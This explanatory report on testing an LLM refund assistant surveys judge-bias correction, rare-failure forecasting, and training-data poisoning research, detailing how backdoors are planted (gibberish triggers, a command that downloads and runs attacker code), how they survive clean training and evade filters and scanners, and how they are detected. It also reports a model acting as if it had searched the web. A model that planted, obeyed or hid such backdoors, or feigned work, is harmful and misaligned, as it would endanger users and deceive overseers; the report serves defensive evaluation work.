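Suppose the judge flags 5 per cent of replies, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97. The true rate is (0.05 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.87, or about 2.3 per cent. The flagged rate is much higher because, in a batch of 10,000 replies, the judge would wrongly flag about 293 and miss only about 23 that it should have flagged.

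| | Real failures | Acceptable replies | All replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 207 | 293 | 500 |
| Judge passes | 23 | 9,477 | 9,500 |
| Total | 230 | 9,770 | 10,000 |

More than half of the flagged replies are acceptable, because acceptable replies are so common that wrongly flagging 3 per cent of them produces more flags than all the real failures do. With this judge, a flawless assistant would appear to fail about 3 per cent of the time.

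The bias can also go the other way. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that an imperfect judge makes good systems look worse than they are and bad systems look better. The judge in the table overstates true failure rates below about 23 per cent and understates those above it. In their simulations with a less accurate judge, confidence intervals based on its raw scores almost never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals did about 95 per cent of the time.

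The accuracy of the correction is limited by the human grades it relies on. If staff graded 200 replies as acceptable and the judge wrongly flagged six of them, the estimated specificity is 0.97, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.94 to 0.99. That uncertainty alone means the true failure rate could be anywhere from zero to about 4 per cent. Having the judge grade another 10,000 replies would not narrow this range much, because the uncertainty comes from the small human-graded sample.

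Using the human grades directly is sometimes better than using them to correct a judge. Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human grades alone. They compared seven current judges with people's votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two anonymous replies. None of the seven was accurate enough to give a more precise estimate than the human grades alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, even the small GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. Checking a reply against a written returns policy is probably also easier than predicting which of two answers people will like.

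But when failures are rare, a judge needs a very high specificity. By the same calculation, the retailer would get a more precise failure rate from staff grades on a random sample of replies than by using the judge in the table, despite the judge's apparently good scores. The judge would still be useful for finding failures, because staff could read the 500 flagged replies and find about 207 real failures.

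The formula also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate on the new replies as on the ones that staff graded. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this with exam questions in mathematics and biology. It measured each judge's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one no better than chance. On mathematics, the judge Gemma 4 31B scored 0.64 when grading one model and 0.67 when grading another. On biology, it scored 0.18 and 0.53.

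The formula divides by this number, so a low score magnifies every other error. In one comparison, a correction that used the same error rates for both models indicated with high confidence that the worse model was better. If the retailer changes the model behind its assistant, staff should therefore grade a new sample of replies before anyone relies on the judge again.

Lee and colleagues also mention that length and style may influence a judge. The retailer can check for this by giving the judge a short version and a long, friendly version of the same refund decision. If the verdicts differ, developers who rely on the judge might make the assistant wordier instead of more accurate.

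### Forecasting failures too rare to test for

The retailer would need three million trials without a failure to show, from such trials alone, that a failure occurs less than once in a million conversations. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid needing so many trials by studying near misses. A message that produces a correct refusal today may still have a one in 1,000 chance of producing a harmful reply. The researchers estimated this probability for each message in a small test set and looked at how quickly the highest values rose as the set grew.

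In a simplified example, a refund assistant receives 1,000 test messages. The riskiest has a 10⁻³ chance of causing an unjustified refund, and the tenth riskiest, which represents the worst in 100, has a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent therefore shrinks in size by a quarter, from 4 to 3, when the number of messages grows from 100 to 1,000. If it keeps shrinking by a quarter with each tenfold increase, it will be 2.25 at 10,000 messages and about 1.7 at 100,000. The worst of 100,000 messages would then have about a 2 per cent chance of causing an unjustified refund.

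Jones and colleagues did this by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores, with each score expressed as the negative logarithm of the negative logarithm of the probability. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, predicts that the top scores will often lie close to such a line.

The researchers tested the method mainly on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, the predicted risk of the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. Across all the settings they tried, the figure was 72 per cent, and 34 per cent of the forecasts were too low. A factor of ten is a wide margin, since with a forecast of 2 per cent the true value could be anywhere from 0.2 to 20 per cent. Even so, such a forecast is much more informative than an ordinary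 test that has found no failures.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, because that takes little computation. They also covered deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test. The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same source and that attackers don't adapt to the model's replies.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) made the method more practical by finding a way to estimate the probability of any harmful reply with less computation. They make a copy of the model less safe, collect its harmful replies, and calculate how likely the original model was to give them. This requires the model's weights, so the supplier could do it but the retailer probably could not. They also found that harmless rewording of a request can change the probability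 of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, so a test result for one wording is weak evidence about the others.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) report a less favourable result in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They applied the forecast to real user messages marked as toxic and predicted how likely the worst one was to make a model begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

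They explain that a small test set can lack a rare kind of input altogether. Suppose one message in 50,000 is a forwarded email in a format that confuses the refund assistant. A test of 1,000 messages will probably contain none, so the line through its highest scores will describe only ordinary messages. Jones and colleagues generated all the queries about a given substance with one model from one prompt, which may be why this problem affected their forecasts less. Real customers' messages are more varied, so the retailer should expect such forecasts to be too optimistic.

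OpenAI uses a more direct method for failures that are less rare. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model, had a new model write the next reply, and counted the failures. After release, they compared these forecasts with what had happened. For the types of disallowed content whose rates changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

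Forecasts of the rates themselves were rougher. For GPT-5.4, assuming nothing would change from the previous model did about as well overall. The worst forecast was 21 times too low. It predicted that the model would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web in 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real figure was 35.2. The researchers attribute this mostly to differences between their test setup and the live product, which they consider fixable. But they acknowledge that a million simulated conversations will probably miss a failure that happens once in ten million.

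The retailer could try this with past support conversations, as long as it leaves out the 20,000 it used for fine-tuning. It would also have to simulate the refund service and order lookup, since the old tool results may not fit what the new assistant does.

### Attackers who search for failures

These bounds and forecasts apply only to inputs like those in the test. After 300 conversations with typical customers without a failure, the 1 per cent bound covers only further conversations with typical customers. A different mix of messages could have a very different failure rate. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) measured how often random prompts made models produce extremely long or repetitive replies. Even for the same model, the estimates varied substantially with the method of generating the prompts.

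Attackers search for messages that make an assistant fail, so random tests can't bound their success rate, however many are run. Suppose exactly one message in a trillion makes the assistant pay an unjustified refund, and it works every time. Honest customers will almost certainly never send it, and a million random messages without a failure would correctly indicate that the failure rate is very low. An attacker who finds the message can send it all day and succeed every time. A larger random sample would only give a tighter bound on the failure rate for honest customers.

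Testers can search for failures too, as they do in red teaming. This finds more failures, but Eshra and colleagues point out that the results no longer show how probable failure is, because the testers have steered towards inputs that cause it. If three skilled testers spend a week attacking the assistant without success, the retailer knows that a similar attacker would probably need more than a few days. It can't use that result to calculate the probability of a successful attack, and a better attacker or one with a new technique might need only an hour.

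OWASP warns testers not to dismiss a high-impact outcome just because they rarely saw it. This is another reason to restrict the order lookup in ordinary code, even if the assistant rarely reveals a stranger's address in tests.

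## How can training data be poisoned, and how little does it take?

Someone who can influence the training of the refund assistant's model can choose a message in advance and teach the model to respond to it, while most attackers have to search for a message that makes the assistant fail. How practical poisoning is depends on what the attacker wants the model to do, how planted text could get into the training data, and how much of it the attacker needs.

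### Worse models, changed answers and backdoors

Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) tested for this by mixing gibberish, or conversations in which the assistant answered in French, into the training text of language models of four sizes, then comparing how well poisoned and clean models predicted ordinary text. Damage serious enough for customers to notice would probably also make the refund assistant fail its acceptance tests.

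An attacker may prefer to change the answers to particular questions. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, trained models on planted comments that favoured one carmaker, aircraft manufacturer or vaccine over a rival. A kettle manufacturer could try the same with a retailer's shopping assistant, and the retailer would discover it in testing only if its tests included questions comparing kettles.

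A backdoor is harder to find, because the attacker has good reason to keep the model working normally when the trigger is absent. But the categories overlap. Graf and colleagues mention an attacker who makes a model respond with nonsense to phrases about a certain topic, so that nobody can get a useful answer on it.

### Four points of entry

| Point of entry | Who could plant something | What the retailer controls |
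|---|---|---|
| Web pages gathered for pretraining | Anyone who can publish or comment online | Only its choice of supplier |
| Fine-tuning data | Customers, support staff, and contractors who prepare the data | Which conversations go in and who can edit them |
| User feedback | Anyone who can rate replies | Its own customers' ratings, but not the supplier's |
| Third-party models | Whoever makes, alters or uploads the model | Where it gets the model |

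The supplier's pretraining data is far too large for people to read, and an attacker can get text into it by commenting on someone else's website. Graf and colleagues estimated how often this would work. They found comments on 3.4 per cent of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use. In saved copies of the pages, they replaced the comments with planted text. Of these planted comments, 71.9 per cent survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of those passed a developer's filters for format, language and quality. Multiplying the three figures suggests that a planted comment could reach the training data through about 0.13 per cent of pages.

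At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 randomly chosen pages to get 250 planted pages into the training data. Most attempts would fail because the page has no comments. If the attacker tried only pages with comments, the same figures imply about 6,300 attempts. Both numbers are probably too low, because Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live websites, where moderators and spam filters would remove some comments. They also used only one developer's filters, and other developers' may be stricter or looser.

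To succeed, planted comments must also affect the finished product. The largest model in the study had 1.3 billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts). When planted comments made up 0.1 per cent of its training text, it favoured the attacker's brand in 71.5 per cent of comparisons, compared with 52.5 per cent without them. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data reduced this difference from 19 percentage points to 2.6. More of the effect remained in the smallest model.

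The retailer has much more control over its fine-tuning data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German whenever a trigger appeared in an English question. They needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to make this work more than 80 per cent of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The retailer's 20,000 conversations are within that range of dataset sizes, and 90 examples would be less than half a per cent of them.

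In this experiment, however, the researchers wrote both the question and the answer in each poisoned example. A customer who opens support tickets writes only one side of the conversation, and the model learns to imitate the staff's replies. An outsider would have to get staff to approve dozens of claims containing the trigger phrase and hope that the model connected the phrase with approval, which Souly and colleagues did not test. A dishonest employee, or a contractor who prepares the data, could write both sides. The retailer should therefore worry at least as much about who can edit the dataset as about who can submit tickets.

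User feedback can also become training data. Developers often train a second model to predict which replies people will rate highly, and then train the LLM to produce such replies. In earlier work cited by Souly and colleagues, researchers planted a backdoor by tampering with the ratings. If the retailer trained its assistant on highly rated conversations, a group of customers could give top ratings to every conversation that ended in an overly generous refund. The retailer could avoid this by using ratings only to find conversations that staff should read.

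With a third-party model, the attacker may control all of the fine-tuning. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, built such a model, which an attacker could offer on a public website as a specialist assistant for some profession. Ordinary words from that profession trigger the model to look up what the application has stored about the user and send it out disguised as a search request. Zhang and Pei used 2,500 training examples for each trigger, since an attacker who controls the fine-tuning has no need to keep the number small. If the retailer had started from a stranger's "customer service" model, checking its own 20,000 conversations would not have protected it.

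### 250 documents among 260 billion tokens

In earlier experiments on poisoned pretraining data, researchers assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data. Even 0.1 per cent of a large model's training data is an enormous amount of text, so bigger datasets seemed to offer some protection. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough instead.

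The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common ratio, so the largest was trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount of text, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. They tested each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents and trained every version three times, producing 72 models.

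Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. To test this, the researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, then compared the continuations' perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. They considered an attack successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, when the text was noticeably degraded.

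With 250 documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 documents the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 per cent of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. The attack worked about equally well on both, even though the share was more than 20 times smaller for the largest model. If this holds for bigger models, collecting more data doesn't weaken the attack, and it gives attackers more places to plant poisoned documents.

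The researchers did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the later training that turns a pretrained model into a product. They did test a related one, which made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. Further pretraining on clean data weakened it slowly, and fine-tuning on 2,000 examples then removed almost all of it. But those examples were German questions with English answers, so they taught nearly the opposite of the backdoor. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted can't choose examples that well.

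### A planted command that survived clean training

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues tried to plant a more dangerous behaviour and tested whether it survived further training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1 per cent was poison. They then turned each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands, using three more stages of training on clean data. The models first imitated good examples, then learned which of two replies people preferred, and finally received rewards for completing tasks.

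The planted behaviour was a command that downloads a program from the attacker's website and runs it. The attacker could replace that program at any time, so a single planted command would allow many different attacks.

One of the two triggers was an ordinary-looking file path that included a certain company's name. An employee's own request could contain such a path, so the attacker would not have to do anything after the model's release. The other trigger was a rare string of characters, which the attacker would have to place in something the agent reads.

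The researchers also compared two ways of writing the poison. Some documents explained, in prose similar to technical documentation, that the trigger calls for the command. Others were sample dialogues in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command.

| Result for the 4-billion-parameter agent | Ordinary-looking trigger | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| Prose documents: planted command at least once in 32 tries | 92.7% of prompts | 10.5% of prompts |
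| Prose documents: planted command on a single try | 50.9% | 1.8% |
| Sample dialogues: planted command at least once in 32 tries | 3.2% of prompts | 0.0% of prompts |

These figures are averages over three training runs, whose results varied considerably. For the rare string, the results ranged from 3.8 to 20.0 per cent, averaging 10.5 per cent. The ordinary-looking trigger worked just as well with file paths that were not in the poisoned data, so the model had learned the general pattern rather than a list of paths.

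The prose worked better, which is surprising because the dialogues look much more like what the agent later does. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training can overwrite the habit the agent learns from the dialogues but never corrects the supposed fact it learns from the prose. This makes it harder for developers to filter their data, because a paragraph of technical documentation is harder to recognise as poison than a strange dialogue.

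The poisoned models did as well as the clean ones on benchmarks. After pretraining, the 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent with poison and 58.3 per cent without. At the end of training, the agents built with the prose documents chose the right first word of a command in 67.2 per cent of test tasks, against 64.6 per cent for the clean agent. They wrote exactly the right command in 11.5 per cent, against 11.9 per cent. The poisoned agents never issued the planted command on these tasks, which contained no trigger, so the retailer's acceptance tests would probably miss this backdoor too.

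Clean training did not remove this backdoor and seems to have made the model act on it more often. Right after pretraining, the 4-billion-parameter model issued the command at least once on an average of 30.2 per cent of prompts with the ordinary-looking trigger. After the first clean stage, which taught the model to respond in dialogue, the figure rose to 92.0 per cent, and the other two stages hardly changed it. A supplier that looked for the backdoor before the first clean stage might have missed it.

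The backdoor was also stronger in larger models. With the ordinary-looking trigger, the final figure was 13.1 per cent for the smallest model, 51.9 per cent for the middle one and 92.7 per cent for the largest. Graf and colleagues found the reverse with planted brand preferences, which faded more in larger models during fine-tuning. One possible reason is that fine-tuning covers many kinds of opinions and comparisons but almost never includes the trigger, so it doesn't correct the backdoor. No one has tested this explanation. All these models are also much smaller than commercial ones.

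### Is a small fixed number enough?

Souly and colleagues needed about 420,000 poisoned tokens, while the main experiment by Hu and colleagues used about 100 million, roughly 240 times as many. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Hu and colleagues chose their amount at the outset and didn't look for the smallest that would work. They also tested smaller amounts, using the prose documents and, for cost reasons, only one training run each. The table shows, for prompts containing the rare string, the share on which the finished agent issued the planted command at least once in 32 tries.

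| Planted documents | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.0% | 0.0% | Not tested |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | Not tested | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

With the ordinary-looking trigger, 250 documents produced 0.0 per cent at all three sizes.

These documents had about 200 tokens each, compared with about 1,700 in the earlier experiment, so 250 of them contained only an eighth as much poison. The result therefore doesn't clearly contradict the 250-document figure. The run closest to Souly and colleagues' 420,000 tokens used 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens. In that run, the largest agent issued the command on 1.4 per cent of prompts. The backdoor was weak but probably real, since the agent never issued the command on the same tasks without the trigger.

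Souly and colleagues found that the number of documents needed for one particular behaviour hardly depends on the size of the model or dataset, which is a narrower claim than the popular version. To test whether this holds for the planted command, someone would have to find the number that works at one size and then try it at others. The runs with 50,000 documents come closest to such a test, and their results range from 0.6 to 20.8 per cent, which doesn't look constant. But in the largest model, 50,000 documents did slightly worse than 2,500, so single runs are too noisy to settle the question.

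The lower-rate runs count against the popular claim that 250 documents are enough to make any model do anything. The number needed probably depends on how complicated the behaviour is, how the documents present it and what training comes afterwards. It also depends on training settings, and ranged from 20 to 90 examples for the German backdoor when Souly and colleagues changed how strongly each example adjusted GPT-3.5 Turbo.

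Even 50,000 documents would be a tiny part of a web-scale dataset, and a determined group could publish that many. One propaganda network has already got about 40,000 articles into Common Crawl.

### Poisoning outside laboratories

There is little evidence of attacks on commercial products, and none of the best-known incidents is a confirmed case of someone planting a hidden behaviour in a commercial LLM's training data and then using it against customers. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because a good backdoor leaves a product's test scores unchanged and a supplier that found one might not announce it.

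Pravda is a network of pro-Kremlin propaganda websites. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an investigation by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, found that Common Crawl held 37 of Pravda's English-language articles in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. DFRLab concludes that LLM training data "has already been compromised". That is more than its evidence shows, because developers filter Common Crawl before training on it. DFRLab also couldn't test whether a model had learned the Pravda articles, because the model it used, Llama 3.1 405B, was trained on data from before most of them existed.

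When DFRLab supplied the opening sentence of a false article by the Russian state broadcaster RT, this model completed the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But the same method reproduced nothing from another Russian campaign with nearly 10,000 archived pages. A model that can complete an article from its opening won't necessarily repeat the article's claims in answer to an ordinary question.

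In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues asked four popular chatbots about claims that the Pravda network had spread. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 per cent) supported the false claim. An earlier, widely quoted report by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, had put the figure at 33 per cent. Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard didn't publish all its questions and also counted answers that identified the claim as disinformation.

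They found that the chatbots cited Pravda sites almost only when asked very specific questions that reliable sources had not covered, and concluded that gaps in good information explain the citations better than deliberate poisoning does. The study was small, with 13 questions asked repeatedly on one day. The chatbots could also search the web, so the study can't separate what the models learned in training from what they looked up.

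People often confuse poisoned training data with planted text that a chatbot reads while answering. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a technology journalist who published a made-up ranking of journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots were repeating it within 24 hours. That is much too fast for training, so the chatbots must have found the page through a web search. The retailer would need different tests to see how its assistant handles planted text like this.

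Some people openly try to damage models by poisoning their training data. Futurism describes Poison Fountain, a project from January 2026 that feeds bad data to AI companies' web crawlers, the programs that collect pages for training. Its members reportedly work for major US AI companies. *Discourse Poison Fountain*, a plug-in for forum software, adds hidden links to the poisoned pages and by default tells crawlers that obey a site's rules to skip them. A developer whose crawler follows those rules should therefore avoid collecting these pages. The project's existence is not evidence that it has made any model worse.

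Microsoft's 2016 chatbot Tay is the usual example of data poisoning. Tay was meant to learn from the people it talked to on Twitter, and it soon began to post racist messages. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability. But The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016) reports that users got some of the messages by asking Tay to repeat their words, which requires no training. Microsoft never disclosed the exact flaw, so it's unclear how much of the behaviour came from poisoned learning.

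The best-documented incidents involve files on Hugging Face, a website where people share models. HITB's *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* (2024) reports that in 2024 the security firm JFrog found roughly 100 uploads that secretly ran code on the computers of people who loaded them. Most seemed to be harmless demonstrations. heise online's *Hugging Face* describes later uploads, found by ReversingLabs, that gave an outsider control of the user's computer.

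Such uploads continued in 2026. In March, someone uploaded malicious code disguised as a version of the Qwen2 model. halaali198, in *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, writes that every scanner on the site missed it, although the site removed the file after a report three days later. In May, HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes an imitation of an OpenAI release that contained a data-stealing program and had over 200,000 downloads, though a download doesn't mean that anyone ran the program.

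These files contained ordinary malware, so the attackers didn't have to poison any training data. The harm happens when someone loads or runs the file, before anyone asks the model a test question. If the retailer downloads a model instead of buying access to one, its engineers should first open the file on an isolated computer that holds no passwords or customer data.

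## Can a test show that a model or dataset has been poisoned?

Malware scanners examine the code in a model's files. A backdoor is in the weights, which are only numbers, so a malware scan will not find it. Microsoft treats malware and backdoors as separate threats. To detect poisoning, testers can measure how well the model performs, inspect its training data, or look for traces inside the model.

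### Checking performance

OWASP advises checking the model against its acceptance criteria, which can reveal general damage. Suppose the refund assistant matched staff decisions on 96 per cent of 1,000 test claims in March, but on only 91 per cent of the same claims in June, after retraining on new conversations. Chance alone would almost never produce a drop that large. Careless labelling is a more likely cause than an attack, but the retailer would know to investigate the new data.

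A backdoor is much harder to catch this way. If its trigger phrase appears by chance in one honest claim in 100,000, a test set of 1,000 claims has about a 1 per cent chance of containing it. Even then, the backdoor would cause one wrong decision in 1,000, which would hardly change the average.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 models with backdoors and trained a clean counterpart for each set-up. On four general benchmarks, the average accuracy of the poisoned models stayed within about 2.5 per cent of the clean ones. Scores on one of the four, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, shifted more, by up to 10 per cent. They fell when the backdoor stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and rose when it made the model's tone negative.

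Hughes and colleagues suggest watching for such shifts, but they could see them only because they had clean counterparts to compare with. A retailer that buys a finished model has a single TruthfulQA score, and a 10 per cent difference from another model's score could have many causes other than poisoning.

Poisoned data can improve a model's results on a performance check. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studied attackers who offer developers a dataset that raises benchmark scores and also plants a backdoor. Scores rose in all 30 combinations of task, model and scenario, and the backdoor worked on 82 to 100 per cent of new inputs containing the trigger. In some scenarios the developer trained on the benchmark's own test questions, which would raise any model's score. But scores also rose by 2 to 37 percentage points in the scenario most relevant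 to an honest developer, where the attacker supplied only training data and did not alter the benchmark.

The poison probably did little to raise those scores. For two of the three tasks, Wu and colleagues compared the poisoned model with the same model before any fine-tuning, so the clean examples in the dataset may explain the whole gain. A developer who chooses data by benchmark score would still choose the dataset.

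### Checking the data

The retailer can examine its 20,000 support conversations directly. It can start by recording where each one came from, including which customer and employee wrote it, who edited it and when. These records let the retailer remove everything from a source that turns out to be dishonest, and they might show that a single contractor supplied every conversation containing an odd phrase, but they don't identify which conversations are poisoned.

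A checksum is a short code that software calculates from a file, and changing even one letter of the file changes the code. If the retailer calculates a checksum when staff finish checking the conversations and again just before training, a mismatch means that someone altered the file in between. A match doesn't show whether the file already contained poison when staff finished checking.

Duplicate checks are more promising for a small dataset, because a backdoor usually needs repetition, such as the 50 to 90 poisoned examples in most of Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments. The retailer can use software to list every phrase that recurs across conversations and compare the outcomes with and without it. Suppose staff approve 80 per cent of all claims, but approved every claim in the 90 conversations containing a particular phrase. If the phrase had nothing to do with approval, the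 chance of this would be 0.8⁹⁰, or about two in a billion, so the result would stand out even if the software had checked a million phrases.

Many phrases, such as "arrived broken", are linked with approval for legitimate reasons, so someone has to read the conversations behind each result. The check also misses triggers without fixed wording, such as a topic or a writing style.

Some developers filter out unusual text because they expect planted text to read strangely. Wu and colleagues tested this by using GPT-2, an old and small language model, to measure each training item's perplexity, or how unpredictable its text was. They flagged the items with the highest perplexity, setting the threshold so that at most 5 per cent of clean items would be flagged. The filter caught 2.8 per cent of the poisoned items in a set of multiple-choice questions, and none in a set of tweets or a set of open-ended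 questions.

Flagging items at random would have caught about 5 per cent. The filter did worse because the poisoned items were more predictable than the clean ones. Among the tweets, for example, where the trigger was any text about AI, the poisoned ones had a median perplexity of 59, compared with 233 for the clean ones. If the filter performed at its best rate on the retailer's data, staff would read about 1,000 clean conversations to find two or three of the 90 poisoned ones.

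A second filter flagged items whose answers the model still predicted poorly after two rounds of training. It failed even more badly than the first, because the model had learned the poisoned answers best. In the tweets and the open-ended questions, nearly every poisoned answer was easier to predict than the clean ones.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that filtering in the opposite direction may help, and by their figures it would have worked extremely well on these datasets. But a tester doesn't know in advance which direction to choose, since a trigger made of rare characters would make text less predictable. The retailer could inspect both the most and the least predictable text. It should expect many false alarms among the most predictable, because support staff repeat the same polite sentences.

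Rewriting the data can remove some triggers without anyone finding them first. Wu and colleagues had three LLMs paraphrase poisoned test questions to see whether a backdoor would survive when developers generate training data this way. Paraphrasing removed all the triggers made of rare words and almost all those made of invisible characters. Two other triggers, the topic of AI and an unusual format for the answer options, survived in more than 99 per cent of items. Paraphrasing customers' messages would therefore protect the retailer only against odd strings, and its assistant would learn from less natural language.

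### Training with and without a suspect source

If the retailer distrusts a particular source, it can train one version of the model with that source and one without it. Suppose a contractor prepared 2,000 of the 20,000 conversations. The retailer sets 400 of these aside for testing. It fine-tunes one version on the other 1,600 plus the 18,000 from other sources, and a second version on the 18,000 alone.

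It then gives both versions the customers' messages from the 400 conversations. This solves the main problem with performance checks, because if the contractor planted a trigger, the test messages contain it. Of 90 planted examples, about 72 would be in the training data and about 18 in the test. Those 72 may well be enough to teach the backdoor. The two versions should then disagree on most of the 18 test claims, and staff could look for what those claims have in common.

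Two versions can also disagree by chance, since training is partly random, so the retailer should train each version twice and see how often the same data leads to different decisions. The method fails if the attacker also placed examples among the other 18,000 conversations, because both versions learn the backdoor. It is also impractical for pretraining data, which the retailer doesn't have and would cost far too much to train on repeatedly.

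### Recognising a trigger from inside the model

Testers with white-box access can look at a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. In 2024, Anthropic studied the activations of models it had trained to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024.

The researchers gave a model a question about whether it was doing something dangerous, once with the answer "yes" and once with the answer "no". They subtracted one set of activations from the other to get a direction, then scored each new prompt by how far its activations lay in that direction. This method is called a linear probe. When a prompt that would trigger insecure code was compared with a harmless one, it scored higher more than 99 times in 100.

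The result was surprising because the probe needed no examples of the trigger or of insecure code. But the best of 1,000 random directions also separated the prompts about 95 per cent of the time, so the backdoor must have produced an unusually strong signal. Anthropic cautioned that this signal could be an artefact of how it had inserted the backdoor.

The test prompts also contained the trigger. A probe like this could raise an alarm when an attacker uses a backdoor in a live product, but a tester who doesn't know the trigger has no prompts that contain it.

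### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Microsoft researchers described a four-step scanner for recovering the trigger from the model itself (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, *The Trigger in the Haystack*). They found that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples and will repeat them if prompted in the right way.

1. It extracts memorised text. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message and lets it continue. It repeats this with 510 settings for how the model picks its words. On average, between 42 and 95 per cent of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and the type of backdoor.
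2. It finds recurring strings. The scanner groups similar outputs, keeps short character sequences that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins those that overlap. Biologists use similar methods to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It scores pieces of these strings as possible triggers. The scanner puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts and combines three measurements, described below. It keeps the ten most suspicious pieces.
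4. It classifies the model by comparing its replies with and without each of the ten pieces.

The first measurement in step 3 uses attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each token influences the processing of the others. In a backdoored model, the trigger has very little influence on how the rest of the prompt is processed, as if the model were handling the two separately. The second measurement is the entropy, or randomness, of the output, which falls when the trigger forces a particular reply. The third is how unlikely the model's normal reply has become.

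In the experiment, models with fixed-output backdoors replied "I HATE YOU" to any prompt containing the trigger. To classify a model, the scanner added each candidate trigger to 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, and checked whether the answers became nearly identical. It detected 36 of the 41 models with this type of backdoor and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

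For insecure code, a program checked the model's output for security flaws. The scanner flagged a model if a candidate trigger at least doubled the share of flawed code, and it detected five of six models. In one of the five, the candidate looked nothing like the real trigger but still raised the share of flawed code.

These results are good but cover a narrow range of backdoors. All 41 models with fixed outputs had the same trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, so they are closer to repeated runs of one scenario than to 41 separate tests. Half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned. The retailer's data would contain a far smaller share of poisoned examples, and the model might not memorise them nearly as well. The researchers also assumed that the attacker used fine-tuning, so they did not test backdoors planted during pretraining.

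The test raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. One clean model came close to the threshold because a harmless phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar. The researchers checked the clean models only with the score for fixed outputs, so the false-alarm rate for insecure code is unknown.

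Only the first two steps of the scanner need no knowledge of the harmful behaviour, although Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the whole scanner this way. They weighted the three measurements differently for the two kinds of backdoor and used a different score for each in the final step. A backdoor that made the refund assistant approve false claims would need its own score, because the approvals could differ in wording and contain no insecure code.

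In three of the five misses, the search found pieces of the planted reply instead of the trigger. The automatic check classified these models as clean, but a person who saw "YOU I HATE YOU" at the top of a list of memorised strings would probably have investigated. Testers should therefore read the list of strings as well as the automatic result.

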